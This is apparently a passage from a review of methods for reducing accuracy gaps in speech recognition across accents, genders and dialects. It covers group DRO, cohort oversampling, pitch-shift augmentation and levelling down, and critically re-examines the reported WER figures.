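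Group DRO seems better suited to tasks with a single label per recording, where the loss doesn't add up over a long output. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), DRO made an accent classifier's accuracy more even across accents. Sampling the accents equally gave a similar average accuracy.

### Finding badly served speakers and oversampling them

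Amazon had no demographic labels for the users of its voice assistant, so Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, used two other methods to find badly served groups, or "cohorts". In one, they compared ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to a given census category with all other ZIP codes, and picked the category with the largest gap, which they don't name. This cohort covered 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes, and its WER was 41.7% higher than everyone else's.

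The other method used software to turn each speaker's voice into a list of numbers and sort speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. The researchers took the 10% of clusters where the recogniser was least confident. WER in this cohort was 65% higher than for other speakers, and the cohort contained 10% of the population, compared with 0.8% for the first method. The two methods' figures come from different datasets. Both methods also select a cohort because the recogniser does badly on it, so they are bound to find some gap.

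Dheram and colleagues tested remedies only on the ZIP-code cohort. They raised its share of the training samples from 0.8% to 9.0% by adding recordings that a stronger recogniser had transcribed. They also tried keeping the original shares and giving the recogniser each speaker's cohort as an extra input.

| Training | Cohort's share of training samples | Cohort's WER, relative change | Other speakers' WER, relative change | How much higher the cohort's WER is |
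|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | – | – | 56.3% |
| Oversampling | 9.0% | −5.0% | +1.6% | 46.2% |
| Cohort as an input | 0.8% | −10.0% | +1.6% | 38.5% |
| Both | 9.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% | 40.0% |

According to the abstract, these methods did not harm overall accuracy. But if the cohort produces 0.8% of the speech, the figures imply that oversampling raised overall WER by a relative 1.5% or about that, because recognition got slightly worse for the other 99.2%. If it had not got worse for them, the gap would have fallen only to 48.5%, so about a quarter of the narrowing came from more errors for everyone else.

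Adding the speaker's cohort as an input to the recogniser helped twice as much as increasing the cohort's share of the training data elevenfold. This is more consistent with a conflict over shared parameters than with a simple shortage of data. But the test set had only two hours of speech from the cohort, so the difference between the two remedies is uncertain.

Some of the gap may come from recordings that are hard for anyone to understand. Three human transcribers all disagreed with each other on 26.2% of the cohort's recordings, compared with 16.9% of the others. Dheram and colleagues suggest that transcribers, like recognisers, may be less familiar with the cohort's speech. Unclear audio, which oversampling can't fix, would also produce this pattern.

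Removing information about a speaker's group has worked less well than adding it. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Parekh that partly removed accent information from a recogniser's internal representation. Both overall WER and the gap between accents grew. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) instead pushed the representation towards a chosen group. In one case the share of recordings that a probe assigned to that group rose from 8% to almost 100%, but WER got worse. A probe's ability to detect a speaker's gender is therefore poor evidence that the recogniser's errors depend on that information.

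### Making men's recordings sound like women's

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, made up for the shortage of women's speech by altering existing recordings. They trained on 504 hours of TED talks, in which women spoke in about 30% of the segments. Software shifted a voice's pitch to a value typical of the target gender, around 250 Hz for women and 140 Hz for men. It also multiplied the voice's resonant frequencies by 1.2 to imitate a woman or by 0.8 to imitate a man.

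Fucci and colleagues tried two policies. "Random" altered half of all segments, giving each an equal chance of a female or a male target, which raised the share of female-sounding segments from 30% to about 40%. "Opposite" altered 70% of men's segments and 30% of women's, always towards the other gender. They describe the result as perfectly balanced, but these proportions would make about 70% of the segments sound female, because 70% of men's segments would be changed to sound female and 70% of women's would be left unaltered.

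| Training | tst-COMMON: women's WER | tst-COMMON: men's WER | tst-HE: women's WER | tst-HE: men's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 8.51% | 10.79% | 8.72% | 6.59% |
| Random | 7.67% | 10.50% | 8.10% | 6.62% |
| Opposite | 7.70% | 10.59% | 8.40% | 7.02% |

Both policies lowered women's WER on both test sets. But on tst-COMMON the original recogniser already did better on women, despite their small share of the training data, so the policies widened the gap there. Fucci and colleagues suggest that the men in that set had a wider range of accents. The two sets contain only 27 and 12 talks, so the direction of the original gap could easily depend on which speakers they include.

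The results suggest that variety mattered more than gender balance. "Random" did better than "Opposite" for both women and men on both test sets, although it brought women's share of the data to only 40%. It helped most at pitches near the edges of each gender's usual range, which are rare in the training data. Changing pitch only within each gender's usual range had little or no benefit overall, and a more general method of stretching the frequency scale made recognition worse for both genders. The gain therefore seems to depend on moving some voices towards the other gender's range.

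Joshi, George and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Every Voice*, used fully synthetic speech to improve recognition for rural women who speak Bhojpuri, a language of northern India. They generated the speech from 25–30 seconds of audio from each of about 100 women, and training on it improved WER by 4.7. Their test set contains only women, so the result doesn't show whether a gender gap narrowed.

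### Levelling down

A gap can narrow because the worse-served group gains or because the better-served group loses. The second is called levelling down. On tst-HE, "Opposite" narrowed the gap between women and men from 2.13 to 1.38 points, but more than half of the reduction came from men's higher WER. "Random" was more accurate for both groups but left a slightly wider gap of 1.48 points, so choosing between the policies by gap size alone would favour the less accurate one.

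*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern at Google. The researchers trained a classifier to detect African American English and used it, with rough location data, to find 8.4 million suitable voice searches among untranscribed recordings. They then fine-tuned a recogniser on searches from southern states, from large cities, or from both.

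| Fine-tuning data | African American English, WER | Other speech, WER | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| Large cities and southern states | 6.0% | 5.2% | about 15% |
| Large cities only | 6.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% |
| Southern states only | 6.1% | 5.5% | 10.9% |

Using all the data improved recognition for speakers of African American English without making recognition worse for other speakers. Using only the southern recordings gave the smallest gap but a higher WER for both groups. An earlier run on all the data, with a higher learning rate, gave WERs of 6.2% and 5.3%. Lowering the learning rate therefore accounted for 0.2 of the 0.5-point improvement. The same classifier also selected the test recordings, so the results may not hold for speakers whose African American English it fails to detect.

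### Whether a successful remedy identifies the cause

Fine-tuning on a group's speech can help for reasons unrelated to the group's under-representation. For example, fine-tuning Whisper on men's audiobooks alone improved its recognition of women. Garg and colleagues don't report a comparison with fine-tuning on the same number of searches in other kinds of English, so some of their improvement could have come from the extra training itself.

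Other remedies work without adding any speech from the group they help. Patel and colleagues improved recognition of children's speech with altered recordings of adults. DENOASR, a method that Lin and colleagues describe, removes noise only from recordings that seem hard to understand and doesn't retrain the recogniser. It narrowed the gap between women and men but slightly raised overall WER. Noise may not be the only cause of the gap, since cleaner audio could also make up for too little training on women's voices.

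A failed remedy is equally weak evidence against scarcity as the cause of a group's higher error rate. Group DRO can fail because the groups' losses aren't comparable, and oversampling can fail because the model memorises a few repeated examples. A remedy's effect can also depend on the recogniser's design. Lin and colleagues reported that training a Spanish recogniser to identify accents as a second task helped the worst-recognised accent most with one design, but raised WER for every accent with another.

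A better test compares extra speech from the badly served group with extra speech from people in general. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Koudounas and colleagues that come close to this. In those experiments, adding data from the subgroups with the most errors narrowed the gap to the worst subgroup more than adding all the available data did.
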